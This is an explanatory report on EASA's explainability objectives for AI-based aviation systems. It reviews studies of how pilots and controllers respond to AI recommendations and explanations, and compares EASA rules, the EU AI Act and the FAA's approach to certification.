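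The grouping is reasonable as long as nobody treats the objectives as interchangeable. But applicants may do most of their work where the guidance is most detailed. EASA gives five anticipated means of compliance for recording, but none for showing that an explanation method reveals what the model computes. An authority that receives a long explainability file should therefore check how much of it concerns EXP-02 and EXP-03.

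### The proposed Issue 03

In September 2026 EASA was still calling Issue 03 of the concept paper a proposal, so the 2024 paper remains the latest final version. According to EASA's announcement, the new issue covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which a program draws conclusions from explicitly stored logic or knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the foreword and introduction, reports that large language models are also now in scope, under strict limits on criticality. In the EASA slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller gives large language models as an example of hybrid AI, which mixes machine learning with logic- and knowledge-based methods.

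According to the blog post, the division between development and operational explainability remains. Neither the post nor the announcement discusses EXP-01 to EXP-09 individually, so any changes to their wording are unconfirmed. The post also reports that EASA describes the operational domain and the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. If so, the input monitor in EXP-05 becomes more important, because it can show that a result came from conditions the applicant planned for, though not why the model produced it.

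The new techniques would make some of the nine objectives easier to meet and others harder. A symbolic system can list the facts and rules behind a conclusion. This gives engineers much of the link from input to output that they lack with a neural network, but they would still have to look for wrong or missing rules.

With reinforcement learning, a map of influential inputs explains only part of the reason for an action. A system that separates aircraft might turn one early because its training penalised late turns, so engineers would also need to examine the training rewards and penalties. The system's actions also affect which situations it meets next, which makes the distribution of its inputs harder to check.

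These objectives are hardest to apply to language models. It is difficult to state a range or a distribution for free text, so it is unclear what an input monitor would check. A language model can also write a fluent justification of its answer, but that justification is also model output, so engineers would need separate evidence that it matches what the model computed.

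## What must be explained to pilots and controllers, and does it help them?

A controller may have less than a minute to decide whether to use a suggested heading, while an engineer can study an attribution map for a week. EASA's ten objectives for operational explainability, EXP-10 to EXP-19, take account of such time limits and apply to pilots, controllers, control-room supervisors, maintenance engineers and anyone else who works with an AI-based system.

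EASA expects AI systems to take over more and more decisions and actions. It argues that, as this happens, end users will know less about the logic behind a result. This could make them less effective in working with the system, and could reduce their trust in it or stop them from developing any. Explanations are meant to counter this, and several research teams have tested explanations or recommendations with professional pilots and controllers.

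### How the need changes with the AI level

At Level 1A, EASA relies on existing design rules. For large aeroplanes the main one is *CS 25.1302*, which requires a flight deck that minimises crew errors and lets the crew manage those they still make. Its guidance covers controls, the presentation of information and how a system shows what it is doing.

Air traffic control has no equivalent rule. The European regulation on air traffic services requires providers to consider people when they assess the safety of a change, but EASA acknowledges that the regulation has no human-factors requirements for equipment design. EASA instead refers applicants to existing guidance, such as the human performance assessment process from SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management.

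From Level 1B upwards, EASA wants specific explanations. The table summarises why.

| Level | Why the end user needs an explanation | Example from EASA |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | No new need | Improved display of nearby traffic |
| 1B | To decide whether to use a suggestion | An assistant that proposes a diversion airport |
| 2A | To cooperate with a system that does part of the work | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for landing |
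| 2B | To negotiate and argue towards a common goal | A virtual co-pilot in single-pilot operations |
| 3A | To judge whether to override the system | One person on the ground managing several drones |
| 3B | None, because there is no end user | A fully autonomous flight |

A higher level does not necessarily require a longer explanation. A pilot working with a virtual co-pilot has followed the whole flight and may need only a few words. Someone managing several drones may be looking at a different one when an alert arrives, and needs to know the situation before the reason for the system's action makes sense.

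EXP-10 likewise requires the applicant to characterise the need for an explanation of each output that matters to the end user's tasks. A pilot using a diversion assistant, for example, probably needs no explanation of the distance to an airport, but does need one for the airport's place in a ranking.

### The five attributes

EASA considers explainability too abstract to assess as it stands, so it proposes five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

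Understandability (EXP-11) means that the explanation has a clear and unambiguous form. End users should perceive it correctly, understand it in the context of their task and be able to act on it. For example, if an assistant marks a runway's condition in red, and one pilot reads this as "unusable" but another as "worth checking", the marking is ambiguous.

An explanation is relevant (EXP-12) if the recipient can use it to assess whether a decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests six things it could contain:

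- the goal behind the decision or action
- the assumptions and context used in training the system
- the system's usual way of reasoning, such as its steps or the weight it gives each factor
- the circumstances it took into account in this case
- any trade-off it made, for example between cost and risk
- the sources of its data

The last item comes from ordinary crew work. Two pilots may have weather information from different sources, and the values may differ, so each needs to know which source the other used.

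EXP-12 is more demanding than it looks because it implies a practical test. An explanation does not meet the objective unless it makes pilots better at telling a suitable airport from an unsuitable one, even if they like it and feel well informed by it.

The level of abstraction (EXP-13) is the amount of detail in an explanation. More detail can improve understanding, but it takes effort to absorb, and a long explanation is useless to someone with no time to read it. EASA wants the applicant to consider the task, the situation, the end user's expertise and the general trust in the system. The designer can set the level in advance, the end user can choose it, or the system can adapt it to the circumstances within limits fixed by the design. Under EXP-14, end users should be able to adjust the level of detail if the system allows customisation.

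Trust is a questionable factor in this list. EASA reasons that people who trust a system may accept a less detailed explanation. That is plausible, but giving them less detail for that reason could backfire, because pilots who trust the system too much would get the least information to help them notice a mistake.

Timeliness covers when an explanation is available (EXP-15) and whether the end user can ask for one, or for more detail (EXP-16). EASA counts training as part of timeliness and calls it "latent explainability". A pilot who has learned how the system works can often work out the explanation without help.

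Finally, EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. The requirement is one sentence long and has no anticipated means of compliance, even though a false explanation can satisfy the other four attributes. For example, an assistant might tell the crew that it ranked an airport low because of crosswind when the reason was the cost of ground handling. The message would be clear, relevant, short and on time, but the crew might wait for the wind to drop and be confused when the ranking didn't change.

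The last two objectives, EXP-18 and EXP-19, cover how end users receive and act on the outputs of the monitors in EXP-05 to EXP-07. EXP-18 requires training and instructions to include procedures for responding to those outputs, since a pilot cannot tell from "low confidence" alone what to do. EXP-19 requires that end users be told of unsafe operating conditions early enough to take corrective action. EXP-10, EXP-18 and EXP-19 have no anticipated means of compliance.

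### What a diversion assistant should tell the crew

Suppose a passenger falls seriously ill and the crew has to choose an airport. An assistant ranks the options by flying time, weather, runway and fuel, and puts airport A first, although airport B is six minutes closer. EASA's guidance on timing mainly covers decisions the system makes, but at Level 1B the crew decides, so the table applies that guidance to the crew's choice.

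| When | What the crew should learn | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Which factors the assistant considers, which it ignores (such as how busy an airport is), and how the airline has adjusted the weights | To interpret a ranking quickly |
| Before the decision | A is first because the crosswind at B is above the aircraft's limit; the wind report is 20 minutes old | To judge whether A is suitable |
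| During the decision | Any change with a lasting effect, such as fog forecast at A; further detail on request | To reconsider before committing |
| Afterwards | The full ranking and the weight of each factor | To review the choice and learn how the assistant behaves |

EASA wants end users to receive information with a short-term effect before the system acts. Its example is a system that can lower the landing gear, which changes how the aircraft flies and could startle an unprepared crew. A Level 2A version of the diversion assistant that also flew the new route would similarly have to announce a turn before making it. Strategic information can come during the decision or action.

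EASA sees no need for, or benefit from, real-time explanations in time-critical situations. That is hard to dispute, but the crew may then have to judge the most urgent diversions using only their training and a line or two on the screen. Training would therefore have to cover the assistant's limitations and a procedure for when confidence is low. For example, if weather data for one airport is missing, the procedure could be to disregard the ranking and ask air traffic control.

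### Changes since the 2024 paper

The main change for end users in the proposed Issue 03 is at Level 3. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports two new forms of oversight at this level. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring that a person would otherwise do.

A remote overseer would need the alert and the explanation together, with enough context to understand the situation without prior knowledge of it. Under delegated oversight, nobody receives an explanation during the operation, so explanations serve only engineers and investigators. As with EXP-01 to EXP-09, any changes to the wording of EXP-10 to EXP-19 are unconfirmed.

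EASA slides from November 2025 also show over-reliance moving from the ethics objectives to the human-factors guidance. This makes sense because an interface's design can make people more or less likely to rely on a system too much.

### What counts as helping

Most studies of explanations measure whether people accept a system's advice or say that they trust it. EXP-12 requires that explanations help people judge whether the advice is appropriate, and acceptance can rise while that ability falls. Suppose a diversion assistant is right nine times out of ten. Without explanations, pilots accept 85% of its good recommendations and 60% of its bad ones. With explanations, they accept 95% and 80%, so acceptance rises but the gap between good and bad recommendations narrows from 25 to 15 percentage points.

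In this invented example, total acceptance rises from 82.5% to 93.5%. Over 1,000 diversions, pilots accept 90 more good recommendations, but they also follow bad advice 80 times instead of 60. The benefit of accepting more good recommendations may be smaller than the number suggests, because a pilot who rejects a good airport often picks another that works. Any real experiment has to measure acceptance of good and bad advice separately, since an increase in either raises the total, and that requires some of the advice to be wrong.

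### Experiments with air traffic controllers

Researchers in the European project MAHALO studied how far a conflict-resolution system should imitate the individual controller and how much it should explain. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes the aim as finding the trade-offs in trust, acceptance and performance.

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports the main experiment, with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that managed the routine traffic and suggested a new heading when two aircraft were due to come too close.

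The researchers varied the source of the advice and the amount of explanation. The advice followed the controller's own style or the group's style, or came from an algorithm that ignored controllers' habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible. The display showed the suggested heading alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe speeds and headings, or with both the diagram and text that included the intended distance between the aircraft. Each controller worked with all nine combinations in two traffic situations.

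Westin and colleagues measured acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload, response time and the distance controllers kept between aircraft. They report in the abstract that the match between the advice and controllers' own style affected how controllers resolved conflicts, how readily they accepted advice and how far they agreed with it. Controllers responded more positively to the optimised advice if they preferred a safety margin close to its target. They mention no such main effect for the amount of explanation in the abstract. This doesn't show that explanations had no effect, but there is clearly better evidence that acceptance depends on how closely the advice resembles controllers' own solutions.

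An earlier project, MUFASA, had similar results. Westin and colleagues report that 16 controllers received disguised replays of their own past solutions, presented as a machine's advice. The controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded faster. Higher acceptance does not always improve safety, because a system that copies a controller's habits will also copy any bad ones.

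MAHALO provides little evidence about over-reliance, since none of its three sources was meant to give unsafe advice. After handling each of the two conflicts six times by hand, the controllers saw each one nine more times in the main experiment, so by the end many probably understood the situation without any explanation. In the Italian sessions, they could modify a suggestion but had no button to reject it outright.

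A second European project, ARTIMATION, compared explanations more directly. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested three displays on 21 participants, about half of them experienced controllers (mostly instructors) and half students at the end of their training. (The abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students, and the method section the reverse.)

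The advice came from a genetic algorithm. It starts with many candidate sets of flight paths, scores them, and repeatedly combines and alters mostly the best ones. The scores depend on the duration of any remaining conflicts, the length of the paths and the number of turns. The first display, the black box, showed only the algorithm's solution and the instructions to give. The second, a heat map, also showed the paths the algorithm had explored, with safe ones in green and conflicting ones in red. The third, a storyboard, presented the solution in steps, with a less efficient alternative and the last moment when the controller could still act.

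For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, looked at one display for up to a minute, drew the solution they wanted and answered questions. The table shows some of their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
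| I understand why the system generated it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the system generated it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| The tool improved my situation awareness | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| It would let me solve conflicts faster | 3.22 | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| I would like to use it in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |

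The fourth row weakens the case for these explanations the most. In hard conflicts, where an explanation should be most useful, participants understood why the system chose its solution equally well with the black box and with either explanatory display. With the explanatory displays, they found the solution itself harder to understand and were less keen to use the tool again, though their confidence and situation awareness rose slightly.

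Almost all the averages are exact ninths, so they probably describe nine people, not all 21. If so, the heat map raised confidence by a total of three points across those nine people. Participants also had to look at each display for at least 30 seconds, so the study does not show how long they would spend on an explanation in live traffic.

Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are not always necessary and see a possible use for them in training. This fits EASA's idea of latent explainability. A trained controller can often see why a turn resolves a conflict, and in those cases a heat map takes time to read but adds little information. The ratings do not show whether any of the displays led to safer solutions.

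### Pilots choosing where to land

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, came closer to measuring decision quality. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, with a median of 2,500 flight hours, and tested them individually in a desktop flight simulator. Each pilot used one of four versions of a diversion assistant on a tablet, with eight pilots per version.

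The simplest version had no AI and listed the surrounding airports with their weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel. A second version also recommended up to three airports and explained its assessment by marking problems in yellow or red. A third made no recommendations but continuously marked possible problems at nearby airports, even in normal flight. The fourth marked problems the same way in normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency. The "AI" was a hand-tuned formula that combined scores for many criteria, and Zhang and colleagues consider it about as hard for a pilot to follow as a neural network.

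All the pilots faced three situations: an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe, and the sudden closure of Hamburg, their destination. In the third, the assistant recommended Hanover, a common alternative to Hamburg with good ground connections. But it did not take traffic into account, and Hanover would fill up with other aircraft that had been bound for Hamburg. Before the study, four other pilots had discussed the same situation and raised the traffic problem unprompted.

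| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved in the engine failure, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | – |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Recommendations with marked problems | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The increase from one pilot in eight to six in eight is statistically significant in the study's one-sided test (p = 0.02), and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The size of the increase is very uncertain, because the estimated risk ratio of 6 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39. The differences between the other versions and the version without AI could be due to chance.

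The effect occurred even though the researchers had told every pilot that the AI ignored anything not shown in the table. In EASA's terms, the pilots had a latent explanation of the assistant's main limitation, but most of those who received recommendations did not act on it. The two in that group who did think of traffic had first ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

The heart attack case shows why a comparison group matters. Nearly every pilot with the AI assistant went to Casablanca, as it recommended. Nearly every pilot without AI also chose Casablanca, because it was about ten minutes closer than the obvious European alternative, so the first group's choice doesn't show that they were deferring to the assistant.

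The time savings also depended on the situation. The 85 seconds saved by recommendations in the engine failure were not statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the other two savings were. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (also not significant), apparently because many had already picked Casablanca as a backup and took the recommendation as confirmation. Pilots with recommendations alone had to check them first. After Hamburg closed, nobody was in a hurry, and decision times did not differ.

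In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was the quick overview of information, which the version without AI also provided. Only three asked why the system had made a particular recommendation, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the figures included, for example whether the flying time covered the approach or whether the remaining fuel included the final reserve. An applicant who followed EASA's six suggestions mechanically might spend a lot of effort explaining the system's reasoning and too little defining the figures.

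The experiment did not closely reproduce airline flying. Airline crews have two pilots, and a second pilot might have mentioned the traffic at Hanover. The pilots also lacked some of their usual charts and tools.

### Do explanations make people accept wrong advice?

An explanation may make advice look better than it is. A pilot who reads three sound reasons for Hanover may check them, find them correct and stop there, even though the list omits the reason against it. Zhang and colleagues call this backward reasoning, because the pilot starts from the recommendation and works back to the facts. They also cite studies from other fields in which explanations led people, including experts, to rely too much on AI.

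The strongest evidence in aviation comes from their own experiment, which tested recommendations and explanations together. No group received recommendations without the coloured markings, so it is unknown how many of the six pilots would have chosen Hanover without the markings.

The results from the group with continuous hints suggest a reason, since these pilots saw markings but no recommendations. The assistant marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, the main alternative to Hanover. Pilots without AI read about the same runway condition in plain text and dismissed it as harmless. Many of those with markings also judged it harmless but found the red hard to ignore, and one said that it made him look at Hanover. Four of the eight pilots in this group chose Hanover. The marking accurately reflected the assistant's criteria, so even a valid explanation can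 push people towards a poor decision if it overemphasises a minor point.

Other results suggest that explanations do not always persuade users. In ARTIMATION, the heat map and the storyboard did not make participants more eager to use the tool. In MAHALO, acceptance depended mainly on whether the advice matched the controllers' own preferences. Explanations can also prompt second thoughts. One of the pilots edited the assistant's criteria to see whether it would recommend his preferred airport, and he reconsidered when it still did not.

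In a direct test, two groups of pilots would receive the same recommendations, some of them wrong, but only one group would receive explanations. The test would need about 55 pilots per group to detect a fall from 75% to 50% in the share who follow bad advice, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At the €150 that Zhang and colleagues paid each participant, fees would come to roughly €16,500, though recruiting 110 pilots would probably be harder than raising the money.

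The timing of a recommendation may matter as much as its content. Some pilots suggested that the assistant should wait to give its recommendation until they had made their own decision. One compared this to good crew practice, in which a captain avoids naming a preferred airport first because the first officer may simply agree. Zhang and colleagues note that making people decide first has reduced over-reliance in other experiments, but people dislike it and get no help while they are thinking. It would also be poorly suited to an emergency in which pilots have only minutes to decide. Giving hints during normal flight is a possible compromise, though three of the eight pilots who had hints before seeing recommendations still fell into the trap.

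EASA treats explanation as only one of several contributors to trust, alongside the end user's experience and beliefs, the maturity of the system, the assurance process behind it, the quality of the interaction and whether the system does what the user expects. The last of these is consistent with MAHALO and MUFASA. EASA also points out that an explanation that reports a malfunction will not increase trust, and in that situation the pilot needs to trust the system less.

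EASA also lists reinforcing trust as a reason to explain a decision afterwards. This helps only if the decision was good. A crew that lands safely at a crowded Hanover airport and then reads a tidy justification learns to trust the assistant even though it overlooked something important. A better explanation after the flight would include what the assistant overlooked.

Companies are already developing such assistants for the cockpit. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at EASA's conference in September 2026. The tool helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. It shares its name with FOR-DEC, a decision procedure that many airlines teach (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says that the tool's reasoning is meant to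 be traceable and that the pilot remains the decision-maker. The pilots who chose Hanover were also the decision-makers, so an applicant with such a product should test it with crews in situations where its favoured option is wrong.

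## Which requirements are binding, and what do regulators outside Europe ask?

EASA's 2024 explainability objectives are non-binding guidance. In practice, applicants still have reason to meet them, because EASA decides whether to approve the product. EASA has also made an earlier version of the objectives a formal condition for small aeroplanes that use machine learning.

### How guidance turns into a requirement

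Aviation law in the European Union starts with the Basic Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, which contains essential safety requirements and gives the European Commission power to adopt detailed rules. EASA issues certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance, none of which is binding when published. But when an applicant seeks approval for a design, EASA sets a certification basis, which lists the specifications the applicant must show the design meets.

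Industry standards gain force in a similar way. DO-178C is formally voluntary, but EASA and the FAA both recognise it as an acceptable way to develop software. A manufacturer that wants to use another method has to persuade the authority that it is as good.

| Text | Issued by | Status in autumn 2026 | Content on explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Regulation | EU legislature | Law | Clear and unambiguous information for crews |
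| CS 25.1302 | EASA | Binding when in a certification basis | Predictable, unambiguous equipment behaviour |
| Special Condition SC-AI-01 | EASA | Final since April 2022 | The objectives of the 2021 concept paper |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | EASA | Guidance | EXP-01 to EXP-19 |
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA | Proposal, with replies to comments pending | Specifications on AI trustworthiness, including explainability |
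| Concept paper, Issue 03 | EASA | Proposal, comment period over | Extension to Level 3 and more techniques |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | SAE and EUROCAE | In preparation | Learning assurance objectives |

The existing rules in the first two rows already come close to requiring some explanation. Under the Basic Regulation, a design must give the crew the information they need for a safe flight clearly, consistently and unambiguously. *CS 25.1302* and the matching American rule require flight-deck equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously where this matters to the crew's tasks. A diversion assistant whose ranking changed with every one-knot change in wind might fail that requirement, even without a rule on AI. But none of these rules requires equipment to give reasons or covers how a model works internally.

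### The special condition of 2022

A special condition is a requirement that EASA adds when its specifications do not adequately cover a novel feature. EASA issued one, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after applicants in several certification projects proposed to embed a neural network. It found that CS-23, its specification for small aeroplanes, did not adequately cover explainability or the ethical assessment of AI, so it asked applicants to show compliance with each applicable objective in the 2021 concept paper.

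Vidot and colleagues had expected a year earlier that the regulations themselves would not need to change. On explainability, EASA disagreed.

The special condition has a narrow scope because it relies on the 2021 paper, which covers only Level 1 systems, where the system assists a person who keeps full authority. The condition cites that paper by issue number, so the 2024 revision does not replace it automatically. EASA published no means of compliance alongside the condition, so applicants have a formal duty to meet the explainability objectives but still have to work out with EASA what evidence would be enough. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway overrun alerting as a likely first application, followed by traffic detection.

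The United Kingdom left EASA at the end of 2020 and now certifies aircraft itself. Its Civil Aviation Authority has posted the same special condition on its consultation website, with a notice directing readers to UK law, so British applicants may face the same objectives.

### How the AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs independent approval under a law listed in Annex I, or because it has a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. High-risk systems must meet the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which include Articles 12 to 14.

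Those three articles do not apply directly to aircraft. The Basic Regulation is in Section B of Annex I, and for products in that section the AI Act applies little more than its classification rule, a review clause and a set of amendments to other laws. (The Annex I entry refers specifically to unmanned aircraft, so it is debatable whether AI in an airliner is formally high-risk at all. The result for Articles 12 to 14 is the same.)

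Article 108 applies the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 indirectly. It amends the Basic Regulation so that the Commission must take them into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components in airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. The phrase "take into account" gives the Commission room to adapt the requirements to aviation. Manufacturers will have to comply only with whatever aviation rules result.

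| Article of the AI Act | What a high-risk system needs | Nearest EASA objectives | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Automatic logs of events throughout the system's life | EXP-08 and EXP-09 | EASA wants enough data to reconstruct an accident, and a crash-protected recorder on board |
| 13, transparency | Enough transparency for users to interpret its output, with instructions on accuracy, limits and known risks | EXP-10 to EXP-17 | Much of Article 13 concerns written instructions, while EASA also covers explanations during operation |
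| 14, human oversight | People who can understand its limits, resist over-reliance, interpret its output, override it and stop it | EXP-18, EXP-19 and the human-factors objectives | EASA varies the human role by AI level |

None of these three articles requires engineers to examine how a trained model produces its output. Article 13 comes closest. It requires the instructions to describe any capability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but it does not require the developer to build one. EXP-01 to EXP-03, which cover explaining the model itself, therefore go further than the articles behind the new aviation rules.

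The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to the AI Act and the Basic Regulation. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

The delay makes little difference to a company building a camera-based landing aid, because those duties would not have applied directly to the product. Article 108 also sets no deadline for the Commission to adopt aviation rules. The 2027 date does apply to an airline that uses AI to select pilots for interview, because Annex III covers recruitment.

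### From the first roadmap to the proposed rule

EASA's first AI roadmap, in 2020, led to the concept paper of December 2021, which is the basis for the special condition. In its second roadmap, of May 2023, EASA wrote that its first two concept papers had "paved the way" for approving safety-related AI that supports end users. The second paper was still a draft then. Issue 02 followed on 6 March 2024 and extended the guidance to Level 2.

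The legal work is rulemaking task RMT.0742. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the basis and divide the work into four parts: a general framework responding to the AI Act, means of compliance and guidance for that framework, rule changes for the domains in Article 108, and rule changes for other domains such as aerodromes. The list of rules to amend has 17 entries, from initial airworthiness and pilot licensing to drones and ground handling.

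EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), it is meant to help prepare for future requirements on AI-based assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2). The consultation was to last three months, but Ryan reports that it closed in March 2026. On 10 September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments.

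A second proposal is to apply the general framework to each aviation domain. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date, but Ryan described it as still to come in September. Halldale quotes EASA as saying that the second proposal will link the framework to existing aviation regulations, so adopting the first alone would probably leave applicants with specifications that no domain's rules yet required them to use.

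Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, is separate from this process. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under the second roadmap. Its new material on Level 3 and reinforcement learning is exploratory, so any of it may need another round of rulemaking before becoming a specification.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and approvals at Level 3B in 2050. If he is right, the rules for Level 2 will exist long before anyone needs them, and applicants will first find out how demanding the explainability requirements are from Level 1 systems.

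### What the proposal changes on explainability

EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a set of "detailed specifications", its category for technical requirements that other rules can refer to, with accompanying acceptable means of compliance and guidance. If EASA follows the pattern of its other rules, a concept paper objective such as "ensure that explanations are valid" could become a specification, and the "anticipated" means of compliance from 2024 could become accepted ones.

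*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone-trade blog 120magl, describes the individual provisions in the most detail, but it is a secondary source and may have simplified them. It places operational explainability in DS.AI.170, a specification on human-centred design, and links it to Article 13 of the AI Act. The same specification covers shared situational awareness between people and the system, task reallocation and error management. This resembles the 2024 arrangement, which already put explanations for pilots and controllers in the human-factors chapter.

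Development and post-operations explainability are harder to trace. The blog 120magl lists no separate specification for them, but it discusses only four specifications, so this is weak evidence of a change. EASA told Halldale that the proposal addresses unintended behaviour and requires traceable records for investigations, both from the same part of the 2024 guidance. But a rule could require records and tests for unintended behaviour without requiring anyone to explain the model, which EXP-02 and EXP-03 do require.

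Two smaller changes are clearer. Waller's November 2025 slides show EASA moving part of an ethics objective, on people's interaction with AI, into explainability. In its paper for the 2026 Asia-Pacific conference, EASA combines transparency and explainability in one theme, which it describes as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs".

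The 2024 definition was about how an application produces its results. An applicant could satisfy much of the newer description with a good manual, which can describe functions, limitations and assumptions without any analysis of the network. The newer wording is from a conference paper and has no legal effect, but it is closer to Article 13 than to EXP-03. If the final specifications follow it, the requirement for engineers to understand the model's internal behaviour could weaken.

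### Which assurance levels are open to learned components

In 2024, EASA set initial limits that barred supervised learning from items at level A or B and restricted unsupervised learning to level D. These limits excluded learned components from the most critical functions, however good the applicant's explanations were.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite work showing that machine learning can fit conventional development assurance up to level C in selected applications, including runway sign recognition. They consider standard verification methods insufficient for higher levels.

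EASA's proposed rule still limits how critical AI systems can be, but the limit may have changed. EASA told Halldale only that there would be such a limit initially. According to 120magl, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and uses assurance levels AL2 to AL6 for the rest. In ED-109A, the existing standard for air traffic software, AL1 corresponds to level A and AL2 to level B. If the proposal uses the same scale, EASA would now exclude only the equivalent of level A and would allow some components at the equivalent of level B.

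That would relax the limit considerably, but the new limit could be stricter in some cases. The 2024 limit applies to items inside the learned component, while the limit that 120magl describes applies to the system. If a system's failure could be catastrophic but its architecture allows the learned item to be at level C, the 2024 limit would permit the item, but the new one would exclude the system. Until EASA publishes its replies and a final text, an applicant would be wise to plan for whichever limit is stricter for its product.

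### The American approach

In the United States, an AI-based system must satisfy the same airworthiness rules as other equipment, including the rules on system failures and predictable flight-deck behaviour. Like EASA, the FAA can add special conditions for a novel feature, and it often settles the details with applicants project by project.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a work plan, not a rule. The FAA proposes to work within the existing certification system, start with lower-risk applications, learn from experience and rely on industry standards where it can. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It also warns against describing AI in human terms, because people and organisations remain responsible for what a system does.

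The roadmap covers safety assurance, meaning confidence that a system will perform acceptably, and explanation matters mainly as one possible source of that confidence. It has no equivalent of EASA's list of explainability objectives, so an American applicant could propose a case based on testing, system architecture and monitoring, without attribution maps. The flight-deck rule would still require clear information for pilots.

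A good argument for the FAA's position is that requiring explanations before the methods are reliable may produce a lot of paperwork and little safety. EASA itself has not yet accepted any particular explanation method as a means of compliance. But a safety case without explanations could miss a fault such as a runway detector that relies on a nearby motorway. The FAA can still ask about such faults, but it has no published list of questions that applicants could check in advance. Applicants to EASA can predict the questions, but often not which answers it will accept.

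A manufacturer that wants to sell in both Europe and the United States needs approval from EASA and the FAA. Even if only EASA asks for an explainability file, the manufacturer will have to produce one, so EASA's requirements are likely to influence American products as well.

Other authorities have more freedom to choose their approach. EASA told the Asia-Pacific directors of civil aviation that it was not suggesting they copy one regulatory model unchanged, and gave them a list of questions to ask applicants. One is how the applicant has dealt with alerts, explanations, override and training. An authority could ask that question without adopting any of the 19 objectives.

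### The joint industry standard

A shared standard may bring the approaches of EASA and the FAA closer together. Committee G-34 of the American standards body SAE and WG-114 of its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing it jointly. They began with a statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (EUROCAE ER-022, 2021). It reviews existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware, identifies where they do not fit machine learning, and outlines what a new standard would need.

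That new standard is ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for developing and approving safety-related aeronautical products that contain AI. SAE has since changed its number to AS6983, and Christensen and colleagues still called it "forthcoming" in August 2026. The standard will not be binding by itself, so its importance will depend on whether EASA and the FAA recognise it as they did DO-178C, and whether they attach conditions. EASA could, for example, accept it for learning assurance and still apply its own explainability objectives.

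Christensen and colleagues describe earlier work that maps evidence for a collision-avoidance system to the draft standard's learning assurance objectives. The evidence includes performance measurements and formal verification of generalisation. The central argument, that the system gives exactly the outputs its specification demands, does not depend on anyone understanding the network.

The argument works because the specification is unusually complete. Engineers have already calculated the best advisory for each combination of distance, angle and other values, and stored the results in a table. The table is too large for current aircraft computers, so they train a neural network to reproduce it in far less memory. They then compare the network with every table entry and copy the entries it gets wrong into a small correction table. In flight, the system checks the correction table first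 and uses the network only if there is no match. In the best designs that Christensen and colleagues tested on two simplified systems, the network reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the correction table covered the rest.

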